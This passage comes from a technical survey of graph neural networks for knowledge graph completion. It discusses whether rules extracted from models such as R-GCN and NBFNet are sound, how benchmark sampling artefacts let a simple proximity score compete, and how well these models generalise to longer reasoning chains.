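Morris and colleagues made some of the datasets deliberately easy by choosing simple rules and adding the rules' conclusions to WN18RR and FB15k-237. Hierarchy rules have the form R(X,Y) → S(X,Y), and symmetry rules have the form R(X,Y) → R(Y,X). They trained an ordinary R-GCN and one in which they set every negative weight to zero after each training step. Accuracy is the share of facts that a network correctly classifies as true or false. They made the false facts by replacing the relation in true facts.

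| Dataset | Accuracy, R-GCN | Added rules that are sound | Accuracy, no negative weights | Added rules that are sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WN18RR, hierarchy | 98.9% | 0% | 98.8% | 100% |
| WN18RR, hierarchy with many more conclusions | 99.7% | 0% | 99.7% | 98% |
| WN18RR, symmetry | 99.0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| FB15k-237, hierarchy | 92.2% | 0% | 97.5% | 54% |
| FB15k-237, hierarchy with many more conclusions | 98.9% | 0% | 99.7% | 52% |
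| FB15k-237, symmetry | 94.0% | 0% | 98.1% | 91% |

Every output coordinate of every ordinary R-GCN was unbounded. High accuracy is therefore not evidence that a model has learned sound rules, even when simple rules produced most of the true facts. Removing the negative weights barely reduced accuracy on these datasets and made most of the added rules sound.

### The cost of ruling out exceptions

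The result changes when the data contain exceptions. In another dataset, Morris and colleagues mixed hierarchy rules with rules that have a negative condition, such as "if R(X,Y) holds and Y has no outgoing S link, then T(X,Y) holds". A network without negative weights can't learn such a condition, because adding an S link can never lower its score for T(X,Y).

They also tried a compromise. After each pass through the training data, they set the smallest weights to zero until a chosen share of the relations could no longer lose predictions when facts are added. WN18RR has 11 relations:

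| Relations forced to be monotonic | Accuracy | Added hierarchy rules that are sound |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary R-GCN) | 89.0% | 0% |
| At least 1 | 79.5% | 0% |
| At least 3 | 71.1% | 8% |
| At least 6 | 69.6% | 30% |
| All 11 (no negative weights) | 66.9% | 52% |

Forcing even one relation to be monotonic lowers performance by almost ten percentage points. Some of this drop may come from the method, because setting a weight to zero can also damage predictions about other relations.

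On the ordinary benchmarks, however, removing negative weights raised accuracy. It rose from 94.0% to 95.2% on the first inductive version of WN18RR and from 68.4% to 75.0% on that of FB15k-237. On NELL-995 it rose from 60.4% to 91.9%, but Morris and colleagues point out that they had little basis in the validation data for choosing the cut-offs.

Many of the sound rules on FB15k-237 can't be sensible. The dataset has 237 relations, so there are 237 × 237 = 56,169 ways to choose one relation for the body and one for the head. The network without negative weights had 13,640 sound rules with a single condition, about a quarter of that number, but few pairs of relations picked at random have anything to do with each other.

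### Averages dilute the evidence

The original R-GCN averages the messages for each relation instead of adding them. Averaging is not monotonic, even without negative weights. Morris and Horrocks prove in *Sound Logical Explanations for Mean Aggregation Graph Neural Networks* that the sound rules are extremely limited in this case.

For example, suppose a network scores people by the share of their friends who are musicians, and consider the rule that anyone with a musician friend is also a musician. Someone whose only friend is a musician scores 1. If they gain 99 friends who aren't musicians, their score falls to 0.01, but the rule still applies. The rule is therefore sound only if the network predicts "musician" however close to 0 the score gets. Since the network's output changes continuously with the score, it must then make the same prediction for someone whose friends include no musicians.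 So the rule that anyone with a friend is a musician is also sound, whatever the friend's profession.

For link prediction, the proof implies that conditions about third entities never matter. Any sound negation-free rule in the broad class the proof applies to is covered by rules whose conditions all concern the same pair as the conclusion, in the same order, such as R(X,Y), S(X,Y) → T(X,Y). A rule about a path of several steps is therefore sound only if rules of this kind already cover it.

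These are their results for networks that average messages. The last column gives the average number of sound rules per network without negative weights, not counting rules that follow from shorter ones:

| Dataset | Accuracy, ordinary weights | Accuracy, no negative weights | Sound rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| WN18RR, hierarchy | 99.5% | 99.8% | 22.6 |
| WN18RR, symmetry | 99.4% | 100% | 0.4 |
| WN18RR, hierarchy with exceptions | 86.2% | 71.6% | 53.6 |
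| FB15k-237, inductive | 68.7% | 71.8% | 136 |
| WN18RR, inductive | 93.7% | 95.5% | 0 |
| NELL-995, inductive | 75.2% | 93.4% | 1 |
| LUBM (types of entities at universities) | 97.1% | 91.5% | 11.6 |

On the symmetry dataset, the network classified every test fact correctly, but almost no rules were sound for it. The network that adds up messages was just as accurate, and all the symmetry rules were sound for it. So two networks can be equally accurate on the same data and still differ greatly in which rules hold for them on every graph.

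Several of the sound rules make no sense. According to one, if a sport was part of an Olympic Games, then the Games dated the sport. According to another, learned on LUBM, everything is a publication. Publications in that dataset have no incoming links, so the network learned to predict "publication" for an entity that receives no messages. Without negative weights, a message can't lower the score of this prediction, so the network makes it for every other entity too. The sensible rule, that an entity with no incoming links is a publication, would have required negation.

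Morris and Horrocks can also construct a sound rule for any single prediction, if they allow conditions that limit how many links an entity has. These rules describe the entity's surroundings in full, with 25 conditions on average in LUBM and 1,914 in one case. Such a rule correctly explains the prediction, but a long one may not apply to any other entity.

### Rules that misdescribe a model, and rules that misdescribe the world

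*Faithful Approaches to Rule Learning*, by Tena Cucala, Cuenca Grau and Motik, reports the mismatch between Neural-LP and its readable rules mentioned in the first section. *GLIDR* (2025), which presents another rule learner, argues that accurate rules are hard to extract from Neural-LP and DRUM because of how they count paths and mix different kinds of path into one score.

For example, suppose a model adds 0.3 for every path that fits a certain rule, and predicts a fact if the total is at least 0.5. If the extracted set includes the rule, it derives facts that have only one such path, which the model doesn't predict. If the set leaves the rule out, it misses facts with two such paths, which the model does predict. An accurate rule would have to require two different paths.

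This mismatch can be fixed. Tena Cucala, Cuenca Grau and Motik modified Neural-LP so that its rules are always sound and complete, with comparable accuracy. Wang, Tena Cucala and colleagues (2024) later did similar work that included DRUM, in *Faithful Rule Extraction for Differentiable Rule Learning Models*.

Even a rule that describes the model perfectly can describe the world poorly. In *Rule-Guided Graph Neural Networks for Explainable Knowledge Graph Reasoning*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) found that rules extracted from several explainable models generally had low confidence. From a monotonic network trained on NELL-995, they obtained the rule that if one team plays against another, the second is also known as the first.

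To remedy this, they guide training with rules that have high confidence in the training graph. They push the weight that links a rule's body to its head to be at least as large as the rule's confidence. After training, they read sound rules off the weights. On most datasets, more than 90% of the rules they examined had a confidence of at least 0.4. Guidance made little difference to prediction quality. On the four inductive versions of FB15k-237, it raised the F1 score by 0 to 1.5 points. Good predictions are therefore weak evidence that a model's rules are plausible.

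### One added fact can refute many rules

The edits by Betz and colleagues and the proofs by Morris and colleagues come from separate lines of research, but a successful edit can also be a counterexample to soundness. Suppose some rules derive hypernym(red, color) from a graph and the model predicts this fact too, but after hypernym(red, piano) is added, the model no longer predicts it. The rules still derive hypernym(red, color), because negation-free rules are monotonic, so none of them is sound for the model.

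That single edit refutes only the rules that apply to red and color in this graph. To refute every rule about hypernyms, an added fact has to outweigh any possible evidence on any graph. It would do so in a model that strictly followed the only-one-tail rule. Such a model would withdraw the conclusion hypernym(X,Y) whenever someone added a hypernym link from X to a new entity, whatever the body of the rule. No negation-free rule about hypernyms would be sound for this model, because it had learned the exclusion perfectly.

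In NBFNet, adding a second hypernym pushes the average true hypernym below a probability of 50%, but strong evidence can still outweigh this penalty, so some rule might hold on every graph. In an R-GCN that sums its messages, a tester could repeat a harmful addition to the graph until the penalty outweighs the evidence. This might not work in NBFNet, because most of the statistics it uses to summarize messages don't grow in proportion to the number of messages.

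A network can have no sound rules without having learned a useful exclusion. R-GCN also had no sound rules on the datasets with only hierarchy or symmetry rules, where removing the negative weights did little or no harm. Negative weights may just be left over from training. On the dataset with exceptions, removing them hurt accuracy badly, so at least some of them were useful there.

Adding a negative condition can restore a rule's soundness. For the model with the point system, the birthplace rule is sound if its body also requires that X is not listed as a citizen of any country other than Y. Morris and colleagues list extending their methods to rules with negation as future work.

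Existing edit experiments could provide a first count of refuted rules. For each of the 1,251 hypernym test facts, a researcher would list the AnyBURL rules that derive it, choose a cut-off, and record which conclusions NBFNet predicts before the second hypernym is added but not after. Average score changes aren't enough, because each refutation concerns a particular fact.

### Soundness and NBFNet

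None of these theorems covers NBFNet. It marks the source entity, which R-GCN does not, and it uses several kinds of aggregation at once. Morris, Tena Cucala and Cuenca Grau note that Huang and colleagues established which rules networks of this type can express, but not how to extract faithful rules from a trained one.

An NBFNet with non-negative weights and maximum as its only aggregation would be monotonic, so the test on the rule's body would apply. It could also represent the birthplace rule without the absurd rule that accompanies it in R-GCN. But an extra fact could never lower a score, so the network couldn't learn either of the negative patterns that Betz and colleagues found.

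Soundness is also hard to apply to NBFNet because it needs a yes-or-no prediction, and NBFNet's benchmarks evaluate only the order of the candidates. A candidate's rank can fall even if its score cannot. In the hand calculation, France has a value of 6 after two rounds. If Anna gains two birthplaces in Italy, Italy's value becomes 12 and France drops to second place, although its value is still 6. A cut-off on NBFNet's probabilities would make soundness well defined, but whether a rule is sound could then depend on the cut-off.

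There are also reasons not to require soundness. A model for which the birthplace rule is sound must repeat all of that rule's mistakes, including the one about David. The counterexamples can also be unrealistic, since the proof for R-GCN sets no limit on the number of added nodes and a user may never encounter such a graph.

The argument for soundness is that an explanation of one case should also hold in others. Tena Cucala and colleagues give the example of a network that learns from past credit applications and then supports decisions about new ones. If a bank tells an applicant that two facts about her led to the approval, but the rule behind this explanation isn't sound, another applicant with the same two facts may be refused because of a third that the explanation left out. Wang, Tena Cucala and colleagues make a similar point about safety-critical uses and legal requirements, where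 people may rely on the extracted rules themselves.

A weaker standard could meet both concerns. Researchers could test a rule on graphs like those the model will be used on, measure how often the model predicts what the rule derives, and report the exceptions with the rule. Morris and colleagues plan to study relaxed definitions of soundness in future work.

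## Do these models reason, or do they rely on regularities of the dataset?

NBFNet does more than recall facts, because it works on graphs whose entities were not in its training data. Some regularities it learns are true of the domain, while others are true only of a benchmark or come from the training procedure. It also has trouble combining what it has learned in new ways. In a test on family relationships, its accuracy fell to about 50% on chains longer than those in training, while systems designed to combine rules stayed above 95%.

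### Three sources of a correct answer

A model that reasons with the birthplace rule also relies on a regularity, because the rule is itself a regularity with exceptions. A more useful question is where a correct answer comes from. A model may rank France first for Anna because its weights store something about these two entities. It may apply a regularity of the domain, such as the link between birthplace and citizenship. Or it may rely on an artefact, a regularity that holds only because of how the benchmark was built or the model was trained.

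These sources lead to different predictions:

| Source of the answer | New graph with the same relations | Longer chains than in training | New split of the same facts, after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall of particular facts | fails | fails | little change, unless more or fewer test facts repeat training facts |
| Regularity of the domain | still works | works if the model can apply what it learned repeatedly | little change |
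| Artefact | works only if the new graph has the same artefact | no reason to work | may change a lot |

The only-one-tail rule for hypernyms is a regularity of the domain if we take the domain to be WordNet rather than English. The penalty on direct links that NBFNet learns when trained with remove-one-hop is an artefact. A model can apply a regularity of the domain even if no rule is sound for that model, because a sound rule must hold without exception on every graph.

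### Graphs with new entities

The inductive benchmarks largely rule out recall. In the first version based on FB15k-237, NBFNet trains on 4,245 facts about 1,594 entities. It is tested on queries about 1,093 other entities, with 1,993 facts about them as its input graph. NBFNet stores no vectors for entities, so it holds no memorized information about the new ones. According to *Learning Representations for Reasoning*, it had the best results of the methods compared on the four versions of each benchmark, with a Hits@10 between 83% and 96%.

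Those figures come from ranking each correct answer against only 50 random entities, so guessing would already give about 20%. Ranking all entities is harder. *Towards Better Benchmark Datasets for Inductive Knowledge Graph Completion* (Shomer, Revolinsky and Tang, 2024) found that on this harder task, Personalized PageRank, a proximity score that needs no training and ignores relations, comes surprisingly close to the models' performance.

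The score comes from a random walk that starts at the source entity and follows links in either direction. Before each step, the walk jumps back to the source with a fixed probability, for example 15%. A candidate's score is the share of time the walk spends at that candidate, so candidates with many short paths to the source score highest.

On the twelve-fact example graph, a walk from Anna spends 37% of its time at Lyon, 26% at Anna, and 18% each at Bernd and France. It never reaches Italy or Austria, because no path connects them to Anna. France therefore ranks above both, although the method has no information about birthplaces or citizenship. The method would produce the same ranking for a query about Anna's profession.

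These are the Hits@10 results, in percent, on five of the inductive datasets:

| Dataset | NBFNet, 50 random competitors | NBFNet, all entities | Proximity score, all entities |
|---|---|---|---|
| WN18RR, version 1 | 94.8 | 82.6 | 77.1 |
| WN18RR, version 3 | 89.3 | 56.8 | 45.2 |
| FB15k-237, version 1 | 83.4 | 60.7 | 41.2 |
| FB15k-237, version 3 | 95.1 | 66.7 | 43.5 |
| FB15k-237, version 4 | 96.0 | 66.8 | 38.4 |

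On the standard version of FB15k-237, the same proximity score reaches only 2.7%.

### Why proximity works so well

Shomer and colleagues trace the shortcut to the way small graphs are cut out of large ones. Researchers usually build the training graph by picking random entities and collecting the entities within two steps of them, with a limit of 50 per step. They then remove the training graph from the large graph and cut out the test graph in the same way.

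Removing facts lengthens the paths between some entities. The source and a right answer usually have several short connections, so at least one tends to remain. The source and a wrong candidate are often less well connected, so the distance between them grows. In the standard FB15k-237, wrong candidates are on average about 0.5 steps further from the source than right ones. In older inductive versions that also contain new relations, the difference is 2.4 steps. Across 25 datasets, this difference correlated at 0.87 with the proximity score's Hits@10.

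The very low result on the standard FB15k-237 probably has another cause too. Its test set contains no directly linked pairs, but a proximity score tends to rank direct neighbours highest. These neighbours can easily fill the top ten, and all of them are wrong. The test sets of the inductive versions can contain directly linked pairs.

Proximity is only partly an artefact, however. It reaches 46.2% on the standard WN18RR, presumably because related words are close together in WordNet. The artefact is the extra distance that the sampling puts between the source and wrong candidates.

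### NBFNet on the corrected datasets

Shomer and colleagues built new datasets by dividing each large graph into parts that have many links inside them and few between them. Separating such parts changes the distances within them much less. They trained on one part and tested on one or two others. These are the Hits@10 results in percent:

| Test graph | Proximity score | NBFNet |
|---|---|---|
| WN18RR, first graph | 66.2 | 75.5 |
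| WN18RR, second graph | 24.0 | 29.4 |
| CoDEx-M | 11.2 | 43.6 |
| HetioNet, first graph | 3.2 | 72.8 |
| HetioNet, second graph | 2.2 | 77.2 |
| FB15k-237 with new relations, first graph | 9.1 | 27.5 |
| FB15k-237 with new relations, second graph | 12.4 | 26.2 |

HetioNet, a graph of genes, diseases and drugs, provides the clearest evidence that NBFNet uses more than proximity. The proximity score almost never finds the right answer there, while NBFNet puts it in the top ten about three times out of four. NBFNet could be following chains of relations or learning which entities often occur with the queried relation, and this result doesn't show which.

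NBFNet's average Hits@10 on the WN18RR inductive datasets falls from 72.2 on the older ones to 52.5 on the new ones, a drop of 27%. Shomer and colleagues attribute such falls to the missing shortcut. But the results differ greatly between the two new graphs. On the first, where wrong candidates are still 4.9 steps further away than right ones, NBFNet does slightly better than its old average. On the second, where the difference is only 1.5 steps, it does far worse. One would expect this if NBFNet benefits from proximity, though the two graphs also differ in size and in their relations.

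On the versions of FB15k-237 with new relations, NBFNet's average rose by 8%, from 24.8 to 26.9, while the proximity score's average fell by half. The loss of the shortcut didn't make NBFNet's predictions worse. Its scores are low in both cases, which isn't surprising because it learns its relation vectors in training and has none for new relations.

Similar scores for NBFNet and the proximity method don't prove that NBFNet uses proximity, since the two could reach the same answers in different ways. Replacing cityOf(lyon, france) with hasConsulateOf(lyon, france) could test directly whether NBFNet uses proximity, because this edit leaves every proximity score unchanged.

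### Longer chains than in training

Testing a model on a new graph shows whether a regularity carries over to new entities, but the paths to the answers are usually about as long as in training. *Systematic Relational Reasoning with Epistemic Graph Neural Networks* (Khalid and Schockaert, 2024) tests whether models can combine what they have learned in new ways.

Khalid and Schockaert used CLUTRR, a benchmark of small family graphs in which the model has to name the relationship between two people. For example, if Anna's father has a brother, the brother is Anna's uncle. A model that has learned how pairs of relationships combine can solve a chain of any length by repeatedly replacing two neighbouring relationships with one. They trained the models on chains of two to four facts and tested them on chains of five to ten. R5 and NCRL are neuro-symbolic methods, which combine neural networks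 with explicit inference steps. EpiGNN is Khalid and Schockaert's own graph neural network.

| Model | 5 facts | 6 facts | 7 facts | 8 facts | 9 facts | 10 facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NBFNet | 0.83 | 0.68 | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| R-GCN | 0.97 | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| R5 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| NCRL | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| EpiGNN | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.98 |

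With only chains of two and three facts in training, NBFNet's accuracy was 0.55 on chains of four and 0.31 on chains of ten.

On Qiu and colleagues' artificial graphs, NBFNet solved chains of three and four facts perfectly, but it had trained on chains of the same shape. On CLUTRR, it got about half of the longest chains right, and these were longer than any it had trained on. So it learned something that helps beyond the training lengths, but not a general procedure for combining relationships.

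### Able to represent it, but not to learn it

Khalid and Schockaert stress that graph neural networks *can* represent the inference in CLUTRR. They give several reasons why training doesn't find it.

One is that an entity's vector mixes information from all the paths through the entity, whereas R5 and NCRL select a single path and work on that.

The order of the steps also matters. Suppose Anna's father has a father, who has a brother, who has a daughter, who has a brother, who has a mother. NBFNet starts at Anna and adds one fact at a time, so after four facts it has to represent Anna's relationship to her great-uncle's daughter. If that relationship never occurred in training, there is no reason to expect the network to handle it correctly. A method that can start anywhere in the chain could first work out that the last person is an aunt of Anna's father, and therefore Anna's great-aunt,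 without having to represent the unfamiliar relationship.

Order can't be the whole explanation. An LSTM, a standard network for sequences, also reads the chain from one end to the other, and it was still right on 78% of the ten-fact chains. (That result comes from an earlier study.)

The reason that Khalid and Schockaert build into their own network is that two family relationships combine into another family relationship. In EpiGNN, an entity's vector is a probability distribution over a fixed set of basic relationships to the source. Each link in the graph has such a distribution too, and the message along the link is

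message = Σᵢ Σⱼ fᵢ × rⱼ × aᵢⱼ

Here fᵢ is the probability that the neighbour has relationship i to the source, and rⱼ is the probability that the link is of type j. The vector aᵢⱼ is a learned distribution over the results of combining i with j. Suppose someone is Anna's father with probability 0.8 and her uncle with probability 0.2, and that the next link leads to his daughter. The message then gives 0.8 to "sister" and 0.2 to "cousin". (The network's basic relationships are abstract and don't have names like these.)

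In EpiGNN, the result of each step has the same form as the input, so the network can use the same learned combinations at the tenth step as at the second. NBFNet's vectors are not restricted in this way, and after many multiplications they can take values that never occurred in training. NBFNet also has separate relation vectors for each round, whereas EpiGNN uses the same weights in every round. With training chains of at most four facts, NBFNet's later rounds may get little training in extending a chain.

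### A different kind of message passing

EpiGNN is a graph neural network that starts from the source entity, just like NBFNet. Its results are therefore a good reply to anyone who concludes from NBFNet's failure that message passing can't support this kind of reasoning. Khalid and Schockaert also removed parts of its design one at a time:

| Version of EpiGNN | CLUTRR, average accuracy | Chains of 10 facts |
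|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Works only from the source, not also from the other end | 0.94 | 0.82 |
| Vectors don't have to be probabilities | 0.36 | 0.30 |
| Messages use multiplication, similar to NBFNet's | 0.29 | 0.31 |

The restriction to probabilities and the way of combining them are clearly essential to EpiGNN. The comparison is less informative about NBFNet. The last two versions do worse than NBFNet itself, so removing a part from EpiGNN may not reproduce NBFNet's weakness.

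EpiGNN can also combine several paths, which the neuro-symbolic methods in the table cannot do. Khalid and Schockaert tested this on spatial relations between regions. For example, suppose region A touches B from outside, and B lies inside C without touching its edge. This path implies that A either partly overlaps C or lies inside it. Suppose A also contains D, which touches A's edge from within, and D partly overlaps C. This second path implies that A either partly overlaps C or contains it. Only partial overlap is consistent with both paths.

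EpiGNN handles this by taking the minimum of the incoming probabilities for each relation and rescaling. Suppose one path allows partial overlap or either of the two ways A can lie inside C (touching C's edge or not), and another allows partial overlap or either of the two ways A can contain C. If each path gives 1/3 to each of its three options, only partial overlap has a minimum above zero, so rescaling raises its probability to 1. An average would give it only 1/3 and keep the four wrong options at 1/6 each. On the hardest problems in the main test, with three paths of nine facts each, EpiGNN's accuracy was 0.80.

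However, the new design doesn't solve every kind of problem. In *When No Paths Lead to Rome*, Das, Peñaloza and colleagues (2025) constructed problems where some of the evidence isn't on any path between the two entities. For example, John is Mary's child and lives in Rome. This doesn't show where Mary lives, because John could have moved out. But John also goes to school with Eve, so he must be a minor, and minors live with their parents, so Mary lives in Rome too. This conclusion depends on John's link to Eve, who isn't on any path from Mary to Rome.

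The training problems had at most two such off-path facts. On new problems of the same difficulty, without ambiguous facts, NBFNet predicted exactly the right set of relationships in 68% of cases and the best EpiGNN in 54%. With three or more off-path facts, both fell to between 4% and 5%. The best model in the comparison, a transformer designed for relations, reached only 11%.

NBFNet did better on problems that needed more than six steps of inference (76%) than on the ordinary ones. Das and colleagues caution that the deep problems in their sample tended to be easy in other ways, so the result doesn't contradict those on CLUTRR. They also found that models solved most of the problems with ambiguous facts through shortcuts, which shows that even a benchmark built to test reasoning can contain artefacts.

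### Is this the right standard for link prediction?

Das and colleagues call systematic reasoning "fundamentally different" from completing a knowledge graph. Missing facts often don't follow logically from the known ones, so a good model has to use statistical tendencies. The example graph doesn't prove that Anna is French, but France is still the best guess. So although NBFNet failed on ten-fact family chains, it may still be a good link predictor.

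Success at link prediction isn't evidence that a model can combine rules. NBFNet beats EpiGNN on six of the eight inductive datasets when each correct answer is ranked against 50 random candidates. These benchmarks barely separate the two networks, even though EpiGNN solves long chains and NBFNet fails on them.

### Models for relations they have never seen

NBFNet can handle new entities but needs trained vectors for its relations. ULTRA builds on NBFNet and can also handle new relations. *Structure-Internalized Rule Language Model for Faithful Knowledge Graph Reasoning* (Zhuo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the two stages that such models share.

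The first stage uses a second graph, whose nodes are the relations. Two relations are linked if they share an entity in the original graph, and the type of link depends on whether that entity is the head or the tail of each. Lyon is the tail of a bornIn fact and the head of a cityOf fact, so these two relations get a tail-to-head link. Relations can also be linked by a shared head, as bornIn and citizenOf are, or by a shared tail, as cityOf and citizenOf are. An NBFNet runs on this graph, starting from the queried relation, and produces a vector for every relation. In the second stage, another NBFNet uses these vectors on the original graph, starting from the source entity.

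ULTRA doesn't use the relations' names, so it could transfer the birthplace rule only as a pattern in which two relations form a path alongside a third. If visited and bornIn have the same links to all other relations, ULTRA gives them the same vector and treats a visit to Paris like a birth in Paris.

On Shomer and colleagues' two FB15k-237 test graphs with new relations, ULTRA had a Hits@10 of 69.6% and 64.5%, more than twice NBFNet's scores. ULTRA wasn't trained on either graph, and Shomer and colleagues had removed FB15k-237 from its training data to prevent leaks, so recall of training data can't explain this result.

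Several successors change the design. TRIX alternates between updating entity vectors and relation vectors, MOTIF uses larger patterns among relations, and Flock replaces message passing with random walks. *Reification as a Transferable Vocabulary* (Pradel, 2026) shows that much of the transfer doesn't require a special architecture. It turns every fact into a node and links that node to the fact's head, tail and relation, so every knowledge graph uses the same few types of link. An ordinary graph neural network trained on 4,245 facts for 30 minutes averaged an MRR of 0.356 on 40 new benchmarks, compared with 0.373 for ULTRA, which had about 130 times as much training data.

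Some of this success may come from proximity. Of the 40 benchmarks, 25 belong to the two families whose sampling method Shomer and colleagues criticize. Pradel took networks trained on that one small graph and tested them on a database of Formula 1 results, where they never ranked the correct driver or team in the top ten. A related model trained on three large graphs ranked the correct one in the top ten in 78% to 100% of cases, depending on the type of link.

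Pradel also found an unusually clear artefact on a benchmark that contains five entities without any known facts. His networks ranked these five above every connected candidate in every query, so the right answer never came first. The training graph had no isolated entities, so nothing in training determined how to score them. Networks trained with the same method on a different graph, also without isolated entities, happened to score them low. Retraining on other data can therefore reverse a model's behaviour in a situation that neither dataset covers.

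### Tests that are still missing

These results measure accuracy, which can't by itself identify the rule behind a prediction. The benchmark edits by Betz and colleagues could identify it, but they concern negative patterns. No comparable test of a positive rule with several steps, such as the birthplace rule, was found for NBFNet on a real knowledge graph, although one may exist.

The same is true of ULTRA and its successors. Deleting a fact from their graphs can also remove a link between two relations. If cityOf(lyon, france) were the only fact that connected bornIn to cityOf, deleting it would change the relation vectors used for every query. The tester would have to check that the graph of relations stays the same, or hold the relation vectors fixed. Zhuo and colleagues avoid part of the problem by having a language model write explicit rules, which a user can at least inspect. A separate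 program then applies the rules by message passing.

No published work seems to examine NBFNet's internal vectors for rules either. The closest is *MINAR*, which studies networks trained on algorithms.

Researchers could use two standard methods, probing and patching. Probing trains a simple classifier to read a piece of information from a vector, such as whether the source entity was born in Lyon. The experiment with random weights suggested that such information may be present before any training, so researchers also need to probe an untrained network for comparison. Patching is more direct. A researcher deletes cityOf(lyon, france), runs the network, and replaces France's vector after round two with the one from the original graph. If France's score recovers, the evidence that the deletion removed had reached France's vector by that round. The researcher would then insert France's vector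 from a graph where Anna had only visited Lyon, to test whether this evidence is specific to the birthplace rule.
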